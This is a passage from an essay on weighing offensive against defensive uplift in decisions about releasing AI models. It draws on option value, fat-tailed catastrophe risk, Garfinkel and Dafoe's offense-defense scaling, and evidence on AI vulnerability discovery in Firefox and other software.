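Patching, which gets most of the attention in the debate over AI, is among the most visible defenses. A patch that reaches half of a program's users therefore deserves less credit than two patches that each reach all the users of programs half the size. Patching's visibility is no reason to avoid it, since an unpatched owner is in danger anyway and dw may well be below 1.

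Hidden defenses are a weaker deterrent online than Lojack was for car theft, because a thief who stole the wrong car might go to prison, while an attacker in another country who runs into good monitoring may just lose access and try elsewhere. Suppose a gang earns $1,000 from each unmonitored firm it breaks into, and loses tools and servers worth $20,000 whenever a monitored firm exposes it. If 2 percent of firms have monitoring, the gang makes an average of $580 per break-in. At 5 percent it loses $50 and has no reason to continue, so the other 95 percent are safe as well. But if AI lets the gang replace its tools and servers for $1,000, it makes $900 per break-in even when 5 percent of firms have monitoring. AI can therefore remove the protection that unmonitored firms get from monitored ones, even if the monitoring works as well as before.

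Defenders can raise the penalty again by sharing what they see. If one firm's monitoring identifies a gang's servers and every other firm blocks them within minutes, the gang loses all its current break-ins, not just one. Decoys help by lowering the share of apparent targets that are worth attacking. Herley suggested creating fake online bank accounts to use up attackers' effort. AI should make convincing decoys much easier to produce, although attackers' agents may get better at recognising them.

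Few owners have good reason to pay for protection that mostly helps strangers. Ayres and Levitt estimated that people who bought Lojack received less than 10 percent of its total benefit, and they concluded that the market would supply far too little of it. Visible protection has the opposite problem, because the buyer gets the full benefit of sending the attacker elsewhere and bears none of the damage done there. If organisations choose AI defenses only to protect themselves, they will probably buy too much protection that diverts attacks and too little that prevents them.

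Repairs to shared components avoid much of this, since they leave fewer vulnerable owners of the same product for attackers to turn to. Attackers can still switch to different software. Zhuo and colleagues note that writing an exploit used to take about the same effort regardless of how many people used the program, so attackers concentrated on popular programs, and one with 50 users was hardly worth attacking. Agents reduce that effort. As popular programs become harder to exploit, attackers may turn to obscure, unmaintained ones whose users were safe mainly because there were few of them.

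## Irreversible harm set against gains spread over many people

Suppose an AI model saves 100 million people $10 a year each by preventing small frauds. It also helps a saboteur wreck a power station, causing $1 billion a year in damage and lost output. The two sums are equal, but many people would refuse to call the model harmless. They might object that nobody can undo the damage, that the damage is extreme, or that $10 hardly matters to each person who saves it.

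These objections often appear together, but a harm can fit one without fitting the others. Medical records that a thief posts online stay public permanently, though the harm may be modest. A week without electronic payments across a whole country would be extreme, but the banks could restore every account. Whether the gains are small does not depend on the harm they are weighed against. Each objection therefore needs a separate test of whether it justifies giving a unit of defensive uplift less credit than a unit of offensive uplift.

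### Harm that nobody can undo

In a literal sense, every loss is permanent. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working is gone forever, and that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions. Permanence matters partly because it makes a serious harm larger. An assessor who has already counted a harm over all the years it lasts shouldn't add a further penalty for permanence.

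Economists have a separate reason to worry about irreversible choices. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about the environmental costs of an activity can lower the activity's value. Sunstein describes their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to loggers. If they preserve it this year, they can still allow logging next year, but they can't restore the forest once it is logged. When people expect to learn more about the forest's value, clearing it now prevents them from using what they learn. Claude Henry reached the same result in 1974, and economists call it the irreversibility effect.

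The effect is easy to see in a case where the gains to attackers and defenders cancel out on average. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its model would cut losses from attacks by $5 million a year, and a 20 percent chance that it would raise them by $20 million a year. The expected effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20, which is zero. An assessor who credited both sides symmetrically would see no difference between publishing the model and keeping it back. But suppose the company will know after a year which estimate is right:

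| Choice | Expected gain in year 1 | Year 2 if the model helps | Year 2 if the model harms | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no way back | $0 | $5 million | −$20 million | $0 |
| Never release | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | $0 | $5 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Release now, withdraw if harmful | $0 | $5 million | $0 | $4 million |

Waiting is worth $4 million, called its option value, because it avoids a one in five chance of causing $20 million of losses in the second year. The company should therefore publish immediately only if it expects this to prevent more than $4 million of losses in the first year.

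Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define this quantity as the value of holding back when new information will arrive, minus the value of holding back when none will. In the example, that is $4 million minus zero. Option value is never negative, because a decision maker can always ignore the information, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. They apply the idea to land in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grew. Breeders might have used the plant to develop a perennial crop. With partly invented figures, the expected future benefits of developing the land were about four times those of preserving it, but the option value was still $328 million.

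The irreversibility effect doesn't justify discounting the gains to defenders. In the table, the company counts defenders' savings in full, and the $4 million is a cost of publishing irreversibly. Discounting those savings instead would also penalise the release that the company could withdraw, even though that release doesn't have the $4 million cost.

The argument applies only if there is a prospect of learning something, because otherwise waiting has no option value. The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development, and economists have since disputed how far the result extends. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it holds widely and that the real exceptions are rather special. The dispute matters little for a company deciding whether to publish a model,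 since that choice is close to all-or-nothing.

Leaving out option value may also matter less than other errors in an assessment. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. An assessor who has badly misjudged how fast defenders install patches should probably fix that mistake first.

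### Published weights and hosted access

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, the company can't get the copies back or stop people from removing the safeguards. With hosted access, customers send their requests to the company's computers, so the company can block a user, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model.

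In the table, hosted access and waiting are worth the same. Hosted access is worth more if people can learn about the model's effects only by using it. Fisher and Hanemann assume that learning doesn't depend on acting first. That assumption fits an AI model less well than a forest, which biologists can study while it stands. Trials before release can measure a model's uplift but not the actual effect of that uplift. If the company learned nothing from a year of waiting, waiting would be worth zero and hosted access would still be worth $4 million.

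However, hosted access is only partly reversible. Withdrawing a model doesn't erase the exploits attackers have already written with it or return the data they stole, and a thief who copies the weights can go on using them. The company may also hesitate to withdraw a product its customers rely on, especially if some of them use it for defense. If the company has only a 50 percent chance of withdrawing a harmful model, the expected total falls from $4 million to $2 million.

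Publishing has its own advantages, such as letting organisations keep sensitive data on their own computers. In the example, publishing would be the better choice if those advantages were worth more than $4 million over the two years. The disadvantage of publishing is also smaller when attackers already have something as good.

### Catastrophes that hardly ever happen

Suppose a model reliably prevents $1 billion of fraud a year but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $2 trillion. The catastrophe's expected cost is $2 billion a year, so on average the model does more harm than good. Yet there is a 98 percent chance that 20 years will pass without a catastrophe, and each of those years would be recorded as a $1 billion gain.

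If the annual chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, its expected cost would be $200 million a year and the model would be well worth having. Experience would hardly help anyone tell the two cases apart, because 20 years without a catastrophe are 99.8 percent likely in this case and 98 percent likely in the other.

If the model also helped defenders remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally bad catastrophe, that gain would fully offset the added risk. But savings on everyday fraud are not evidence that the risk of catastrophe has fallen.

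An assessor who includes the $2 trillion catastrophe must still decide how to treat even worse and rarer events. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that such events can dominate the analysis. He reasoned that people estimate how variable the world is from a limited record with few extreme events, so they must allow for it being more variable than it looks. Allowing for this gives the distribution of possible losses a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases.

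Weitzman then makes the common assumption that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, without limit. Combined with the fat tail, this assumption can make the expected value of one more unit of consumption infinite. Analysts can avoid this result by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but then the conclusion depends heavily on the value chosen, which they cannot estimate from past losses.

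Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that fat tails alone aren't enough. In a simplified version of the argument, c is what people have left to consume after a disaster. When c is small, its probability density is roughly proportional to c^k, and the harm is roughly proportional to c^(1−α), where α is above 1 and measures how strongly people want to avoid extreme poverty. Expected harm is finite only if

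k + 2 > α

With k at 1.5 and α at 2.5, expected harm is finite. With k at 1 and α at 3.5, it is infinite. The same thing can happen with plain dollars. Both tails in this table are fat by Weitzman's definition if the pattern continues:

| Size of loss | Chance per year, slow decline | Expected loss | Chance per year, fast decline | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 million | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
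| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 1 in 10 million | $100,000 |

With the slow decline, each further row adds another $100 million, so the total grows without limit. With the fast decline, the total levels off at about $111 million, and an assessor who ignored everything above $10 billion would miss only about 1 percent of it.

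Nordhaus also objects to the assumption about welfare, which implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of its hitting the Earth. No society would do that. The most useful objection for deciding whether to release a model is that if nothing could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they would have no bearing on which policy to choose. Similarly, a disaster that is equally likely with or without the model does not affect the comparison, however terrible it would be. The assessor needs to know how much the model changes the chance of catastrophe. That change is smaller than the total chance and even harder to estimate.

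Nordhaus found no convincing case, including climate change, in which the risk of extreme outcomes makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis impossible, but he agreed that extreme events are sometimes enormously important. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular form. The part of the argument that survives best is the simplest one, that a long run of quiet years is little evidence of the worst that could happen. An assessor therefore can't treat those years as proof that defensive gains have kept up.

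### Small gains for many people

A $10 gain for each of 100 million people adds up to $1 billion. Someone who dismissed that gain as trivial would presumably dismiss later ones like it too, until everyone was noticeably poorer than they would otherwise have been.

Many defensive gains also look smaller than they are. Suppose a repair to a web browser removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that a user will lose $10,000 to a thief. The average gain is only $10 a year for each of 100 million users, but each year about 100,000 people avoid losing $10,000 without ever knowing it. Similarly, lowering 100 million people's risk of death by one in a million saves about 100 lives. An assessor has no good reason to give these gains less weight than equally large losses just because nobody can name the people who benefit.

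Gains that really are small for each person can count for less than an equal dollar loss to one person. Suppose 9,001 people have $100,000 each, and an AI model brings 9,000 of them $10 each but costs the last one $90,000. The dollar amounts cancel. But economists often assume that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to everyone, so that welfare follows the natural logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, the loss lowers total welfare by 2.3 units and the gains together raise it by 0.9, so each dollar gained offsets only about 39 cents of the loss.

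Compensation can remove the difference. If the unlucky person had full insurance and the other 9,000 each paid $10 toward the claim, everyone would be back at $100,000. In practice, people who benefit from a model rarely compensate those it harms. A small charity may be uninsured, and payment cannot bring back someone who died.

Some philosophers deny that small benefits to many people can ever add up to outweigh a terrible harm to one person. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a television worker trapped under equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions are watching, but Scanlon thinks the rescuers shouldn't wait for the match to end, however large the audience. This is persuasive about entertainment, but less so about security, where each person's small benefit is often a slightly lower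 chance of a serious loss. People also accept a small risk of death for convenience whenever they drive to a shop.

Defensive gains also have a ceiling. If attacks cost an industry $10 billion a year, a perfect defense saves only $10 billion, but there is no such limit on the losses attackers can add. A tenfold improvement in defense cuts the losses to $1 billion, and a tenfold increase in attacks raises them to $100 billion. If both happen in the same industry, losses stay at $10 billion and the gains cancel. But if one such industry gets the better defense and another suffers the extra attacks, their combined losses rise from $20 billion to $101 billion. Sharing the gains unevenly therefore weakens the case for symmetric crediting far more than spreading them thinly does. Uneven sharing is likely when only well-run organisations can use the tools.

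An assessor should discount gains for being spread over many people only when each person's gain is small and the victims go uncompensated. The same discount should then apply to harm spread over many people, as when an attacker steals $10 each from a million people, so it doesn't count against defense in particular.

### Why a released pathogen differs from most cyberattacks

Victims of computer crime can often recover. A company can restore its files from backups and reset its passwords, and a bank can refund stolen money. Lohn reports that many people regard the effects of cyberattacks so far as small and reversible, but suggests that this may be becoming less true. The malware NotPetya caused billions of dollars in losses in 2017, and attacks on healthcare and critical infrastructure, such as the one on the American fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline, have become more common. Lohn also warns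 that attacks may not stay mild, because the past ones took place during a period of relative peace between the strongest cyber powers. Terrorists have lacked the skill for very damaging attacks, but capable AI tools could provide it.

Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once it is spreading, and the remedy comes slowly. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but the first vaccines to complete large trials didn't reach the public until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. An AI model that had designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days out of eleven months. Each person also needs a separate dose, whereas software makers can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost.

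Measured uplift in vaccine design is therefore a poor guide to how many deaths would be prevented, much as measured uplift in finding software flaws is a poor guide to how many computers would be protected. However, a tool that sped up the slow stages enough to deliver vaccines ten days sooner could prevent a great many deaths. If infections double every week, they multiply by about 2.7 in ten days.

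The evidence on the attackers' side is also thin. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result doesn't establish how much the models would have helped. But if the companies had released them without safeguards and been wrong about the risk, adding safeguards later could not have undone the harm.

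Some cyberattacks are closer to a pathogen than to a stolen credit card:

| Cyber harm | What people can restore | What they can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent bank transfer | The money, if the bank refunds it | The time spent sorting it out |
| Ransomware at a firm with good backups | Files and systems | Business lost in the meantime |
| Theft of medical records or private messages | The security of the system | The secrecy of what the thief took |
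| Ransomware at a hospital | Files and systems | The lives of patients who die because care comes too late |
| Sabotage of industrial equipment | The equipment, perhaps after many months | Any lives lost, and the missing output |
| Malware that spreads by itself | Most of the infected machines | Data that nobody backed up |

Attacks are most like a pathogen when they kill people or destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace. The harm from stolen secrets is just as permanent but usually much less severe. For example, the records that attackers took from Equifax included birth dates, which people can't change as they would a password. Malware that spreads by itself is also like a pathogen, because its maker loses control of where it goes. But owners can disconnect an infected computer and repair it within hours, which isn't possible with an infected person.

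These differences matter most when one model has abilities in several fields. If an assessor adds up all the model's defensive uplift, thousands of repaired browsers might appear to offset a slightly higher chance of an epidemic. The repairs are valuable, but they do nothing to prevent or limit an epidemic. To compare the two, the assessor has to estimate the expected harm that the repairs prevent and the expected harm that the extra epidemic risk adds, including how severe and lasting each would be.

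### What waiting costs

Withholding a model can also cause permanent harm. If the model would have helped a hospital stop an attack in March, releasing it in June won't bring back a patient who died because of the attack. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, supports extra precautions against irreversible harm but adds that sometimes every option risks such harm, and that regulation itself can cause it. Elsewhere, Sunstein calls universal precaution "paralyzing", because it would forbid every step, "including no step at all". For example, a country that burns less fossil fuel to limit climate change may rely more on nuclear power, which carries its own risk of permanent harm.

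Suppose that, in the two-year example, a wave of attacks is under way and releasing the model now would prevent an extra $6 million of losses in the first year. Publishing is then worth $6 million and waiting is still worth $4 million, so the company should publish rather than wait, even though it can never take the weights back. Hosted access is worth $10 million, more than either, because it helps defenders during the wave and lets the company withdraw the model later.

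Sunstein is right that permanence can't settle the matter, but the two choices still differ. A company that waits a month loses a month of benefits and can then reconsider, whereas publishing a model can't be undone. This difference shrinks if waiting uses up an opportunity that won't return. Suppose a rival is going to publish a similar model in six months. If the company waits, defenders who could have spent those months repairing their software will be unprepared for attackers using the rival's model, and releasing the first model afterwards won't give them the time back.

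Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

One response is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call maximin. An article in Lawfare argues that this can justify regulating AI before anyone can quantify its costs and benefits, if the regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, answers that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that Sunstein thinks now look badly out of date.

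Sunstein doesn't reject maximin altogether. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made most sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities, some outcomes are unacceptable, and people care very little about what they would gain by taking the risk. Sunstein builds on this by asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people lose by avoiding it. Following maximin would mean choosing a ban that avoids a possible loss of $10 million a year but gives up a possible gain of $2 billion, which probably isn't sensible.

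The case for focusing on catastrophe therefore depends partly on the gains being small, so the assessor has to look at what each ability is good for. Most users might lose nothing if a model's detailed help with dangerous pathogens were withheld, and approved laboratories could still have access to it. The loss could be large, however, if the restriction covered the model's ability to find flaws in a browser that 100 million people use.

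## Conditions under which defense gains more

Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 100 of them at random. Defenders fix all the flaws they find, but on average these include only ten of the attackers' 100, so attackers can still use 90. If an AI model doubles each side's finds to 200, attackers benefit, because they can then use 160. But if each side was already finding 400, doubling that to 800 helps defenders, because the number attackers can use falls from 240 to 160.

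The example uses a model from Garfinkel and Dafoe's (2019) *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* Jervis had asked how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the answer can change with how much both sides already spend.

### Why more effort can favor attackers first and defenders later

In the model, a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find D. The expected number that attackers can still use is

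A × (N − D)/N

The fraction is the share of flaws that defenders have missed. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share defenders miss | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 250 | 75% | 188 |
| 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 750 | 25% | 188 |
| 900 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | None | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly every extra flaw they discover. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, further equal progress leaves attackers with fewer flaws they can use.

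If AI multiplies both sides' discoveries by k, defenders come out ahead when they were already finding more than 1/(k + 1) of the flaws. That threshold is a third for a doubling and 9 percent for a tenfold gain. A large equal gain can therefore favor defenders where a small one would favor attackers, because it carries both sides past the peak.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume for simplicity that what attackers find is independent of what defenders find, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They report that reasonable changes to these assumptions leave the basic pattern intact, but the numbers do change. If each round of searching instead finds a fixed share of the remaining flaws, defenders must already be finding 38 percent of the flaws to benefit from a doubling of effort, and about 17 percent to benefit from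 a tenfold increase.

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a land invasion. An attacker can mass troops against a thin section of the defender's line, but a defender with enough troops for the whole front leaves no thin sections. France's Maginot Line covered only part of the route from Germany in 1940, partly because of its cost, and the German army went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France's defense would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

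They give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

1. fully protecting any one point stops attacks there;
2. with enough investment, defenders can fully protect every point;
3. with less investment, attackers can find gaps;
4. attackers achieve something if they succeed anywhere, and nothing if they fail everywhere.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose attackers fire ten missiles at a ship, and the ship fires one interceptor at each, which works 80 percent of the time. On average, two missiles get through, and if both sides fire 100, twenty do. Adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors never reduces that number, because interceptors can't form a solid wall around the ship. Fraudulent emails may be more like missiles than like software flaws, since a criminal can always write another one. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave such scams, and attacks with pathogens,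 to later work.

The pattern also depends on defenders keeping pace, and Murphy and Stone argue that many companies don't. If attackers go from finding 100 flaws to finding 800 while defenders stay at 100, the number attackers can use rises from 90 to 720. Even determined defenders may need to find almost every flaw. If each side finds 990, attackers can still use about ten, and one may be enough.

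### Whether a fix exists and how it spreads

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) addresses the related question of whether publishing research that could be misused makes people safer. Publication helps attackers less if they would have learned the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. It helps them most when they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Defenders gain more when a good fix exists, when many people work on finding it, and when it spreads easily.

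The last two columns of the table follow their comparison of fields:

| What researchers publish | Does a good fix exist? | How does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a website | Usually | The owner changes the site once, for everyone |
| A flaw in a downloaded program | Usually, within weeks | Often by automatic update |
| A way to copy a building's master key | Only replacing the lock system | By hand, one building at a time |
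| How to make a virus that resists vaccines | Perhaps not | No fix to spread |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defense against the bomb | No fix to spread |

Knowledge about software flaws tends to favor defenders more than knowledge about pathogens or bombs does. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming, without checking, that the same holds for AI. AI can also exploit human behavior, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

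They also reject the excuse that someone else would soon have published the same thing. An AI company could use that excuse for every release, and so could each of its rivals. Researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Together, the two papers suggest five conditions under which defenders should gain more from AI, each of which someone could test:

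| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Flaws are few enough to exhaust | Whether repeated searches of the same code find fewer serious flaws |
| Both sides find the same flaws | How far independent searches overlap |
| One fix protects many people | How many users each patch covers |
| Fixes install themselves | The share of systems updated before attacks begin |
| Defenders get the capability first | How much they fix before attackers have a comparable model |

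A browser that updates itself meets the third and fourth conditions well, but a hospital scanner that has to wait for its manufacturer to update it doesn't. The evidence on the other three conditions is much less settled.

### Whether both sides find the same flaws

In 2005, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by hunting for flaws, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people find the same flaw. RAND examined about 200 exploits for flaws that their holders had kept secret. According to CyberScoop, other people had discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), examined more than 2,600 flaws and found a rediscovery rate of 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent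 for Android.

If attackers rediscovered flaws at these rates, defenders who fixed 100 flaws removed only about 6 to 13 that attackers had also found. The rates are an imperfect guide to what attackers know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often secret flaws became public, while critics of keeping flaws secret worry that hostile governments will find them and tell nobody.

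Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that different automated tools might find the same flaws more often than different people do, which would help defenders. So far the evidence from AI is mixed. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed false alarms and repeats, 121 possible flaws remained. All three models had found one of these, two models had found another 20, and the remaining 100 each came from a single model.

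By these counts, a flaw found by one model had about a 16 percent chance of also being found by a particular other model, close to the Harvard rate for people. A defender running two of the models would have found 30 percent of the flaws found by the third. But running all three cost only $355, so a defender could easily use every model that an attacker might. Checking the results would be the larger expense, since the models initially produced 446 reports.

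Using the same model as the attacker helps a defender only if the model finds the same flaws each time. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could find real flaws that other AI systems had already found. Together, the models found most of them, but no single run did. Four runs of a model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one run, and spreading the runs across different models worked better still. The low overlap in Echo's test may therefore reflect how briefly the models searched as much as what they could find.

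Google's security researchers found more overlap between an AI system and a fuzzer. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared the two on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with a 25 percent overlap. The method behind the 25 percent figure tends to miss matches, so the researchers also ran dedicated experiments, which put the overlap at roughly 60 percent.

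The difference between these estimates could decide which side gains. Suppose attackers used to find 100 flaws and defenders found 13 of them, leaving 87 that defenders had missed. If AI doubles the attackers' discoveries to 200, defenders need to find about 57 percent of them to bring the number missed back to 87. Finding 60 percent would leave 80, but finding 16 percent would leave 168.

Maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, often receive reports of the same bug from different people. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who said in April that the security team was getting 5 to 10 reports a day, most of them correct. Tarreau added that duplicates had begun to arrive daily, which "never happened before". By May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, Linux's creator called the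 private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". New rules require people to report AI-found bugs publicly because, according to documentation quoted by Slashdot, such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor applies here because keeping a bug secret protects nobody if attackers can quickly find it themselves. Overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find helps defenders only if they fix the shared flaws before attackers exploit them. If defenders are slow, a high overlap means that attackers probably know about the flaws defenders are still fixing.

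### Whether Firefox is running out of flaws

Mozilla believes that defenders can eventually find all the flaws in Firefox, and the browser is the best public test of that belief. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 flaws that the model found for one release as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025.

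Finding many flaws at once could mean that Mozilla is removing most of those that exist or that Firefox has more than anyone thought. Later counts should show which is true, but they are hard to compare. Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). That is fewer than in April's release. However, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September, so each release has less time to accumulate fixes. Mozilla also now separately lists many bugs that it used to group under one entry.

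Newer models are still finding flaws in Firefox after half a year of intensive searching. In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified 81 previously undisclosed ones (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some of these may have been in code that Mozilla added after April, so a fairer test would run each new model on the April version and count the serious flaws that nobody had found before.

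Other projects also show little sign of running out of flaws. In October, curl's lead developer told a conference that the rate of reports was not slowing (Stenberg, 2026, slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). An older study found that the supply of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD was declining, but Ozment notes in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that later data indicated the decline began later and was slower than first estimated.

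Overlap between searches gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If two people each find 50 flaws in a program and 10 are the same, each has found a fifth of what the other found, which suggests a total of about 250. The same reasoning applied to Echo's three models gives about 300 possible flaws in the three projects, of which the models together found 121, or about 40 percent. The true total is probably higher, because easy flaws turn up in every search, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Still, 40 percent would be past the point at which another doubling starts to favor defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

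In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, the organisers planted a known number of vulnerabilities. Seven teams' systems found 54 of them, most of the total, in four hours of computing, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. The systems also patched 43 and found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have survived years of expert attention, so the high success rate may not carry over to Firefox.

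Defenders don't need to find every flaw when an attack requires several. Mozilla says a single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage. Suppose an attacker has found ten flaws in each of two layers, and defenders have independently found 90 percent of all flaws. The attacker has a 65 percent chance of having a usable flaw in any one layer, but only a 42 percent chance of having one in both. If defenders find 99 percent, those chances fall to about 10 percent and 1 percent.

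### New flaws from AI-written code

Programmers add flaws to a program while defenders remove them, so the number of flaws may settle well above zero. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws a month and defenders find and fix 10 percent of the existing ones each month. The total settles at 200, because 10 percent of 200 is 20. If AI helps defenders find and fix 50 percent each month, the total falls to 40. But if AI also helps programmers write so much more code that they add 100 flaws a month, the total goes back to 200.

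AI models tend to repeat their mistakes. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found 17 vulnerabilities in code from three models, including nine that appeared in the code of all three. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that the visible features of an AI-built website could often predict its hidden flaws. For one model, Gemini-3 Pro, the recurrence rate for a given feature was 51 percent. An attacker who recognised which model had built a site would have a good idea of where to look for flaws.

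These flaws are also easier to eliminate because models repeat them. A developer who knows a model's common mistakes can check for them before releasing anything, and the company that makes the model can train it to stop making them. Mozilla plans to have AI scan each change to Firefox as programmers make it, which would keep any flaw caught at that stage from reaching users or attackers.

AI-written repairs can add flaws too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of 2026 to patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the program worked. Few patches met that standard, and some passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Six hard cases can't show how often AI patches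 fail in general, but they are a reason to keep skilled engineers involved. That need for engineers limits how many flaws defenders can fix each month.

### Ruling out whole kinds of flaw

Defenders can avoid searching for some flaws by making them impossible. Mozilla had received several reports of attacks that escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering certain shared objects. It made those objects unchangeable by default instead of repairing each flaw separately. When Mozilla later reviewed what its AI models had tried, it found many attempts at the same kind of escape. The change had blocked all of them, despite the models' greater skill.

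In older programming languages such as C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each traced about 70 percent of their serious vulnerabilities to memory errors. After Google began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, such errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, even though most of the old code remained. AI could speed up the conversion of old code, but the converted program may contain other kinds of mistakes.

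Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. A computer checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, whose developers completed the main proof in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years and covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code, while a browser has millions. AI models have become good at writing computer-checked proofs in mathematics, so they could greatly reduce the labor that verification requires.

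A tool that writes such proofs favors defenders unusually strongly, because an attacker gains nothing from a proof that a flaw is absent. An assessor could reasonably give it more defensive credit than a tool that finds flaws for anyone who runs it. But the proof doesn't cover a mistake that the specification permits, a fault in the processor or a stolen password. Protective layers can also have flaws. One of the bugs that AI found in Firefox was in the checks on data leaving a sandbox.

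### Turning a flaw into an attack

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model counts known flaws rather than working exploits. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview found clearer evidence of gains in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Gains in exploitation favor attackers, who need exploits more than defenders do. Mozilla, for example, generally doesn't build exploits and treats certain kinds of crash as dangerous without further proof.

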